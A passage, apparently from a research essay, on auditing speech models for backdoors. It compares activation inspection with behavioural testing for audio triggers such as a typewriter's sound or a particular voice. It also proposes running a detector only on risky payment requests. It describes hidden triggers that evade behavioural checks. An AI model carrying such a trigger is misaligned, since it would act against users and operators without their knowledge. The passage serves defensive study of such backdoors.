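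Inspecting internals should have the clearest advantage when an auditor comes close to the trigger without finding it. The sound of a different typewriter, for example, might shift the encoder's activations but leave the transcript unchanged, so a behavioural test would miss this. Prompts related to the trigger stood out in this way in Haselhorst and colleagues' text experiments, but no one has shown the same for sounds. This would be easy to test by playing the typewriter model a range of clicks and noting whether the activations or the transcripts change first.

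If playing the trigger changes the transcript, the auditor can detect the backdoor without the activations. When the trigger is Judi Dench's voice, the hard part is thinking to play it, and published work on speech so far gives little evidence that activations can suggest whose voice to try.

Until they can, a company might check the model once before deployment and then run STEP only on requests that could do serious harm. If a voice agent receives 20 payment requests a day, an error rate of 4.54% means about one false alarm a day, which the company could handle by asking the customer to confirm the payment.
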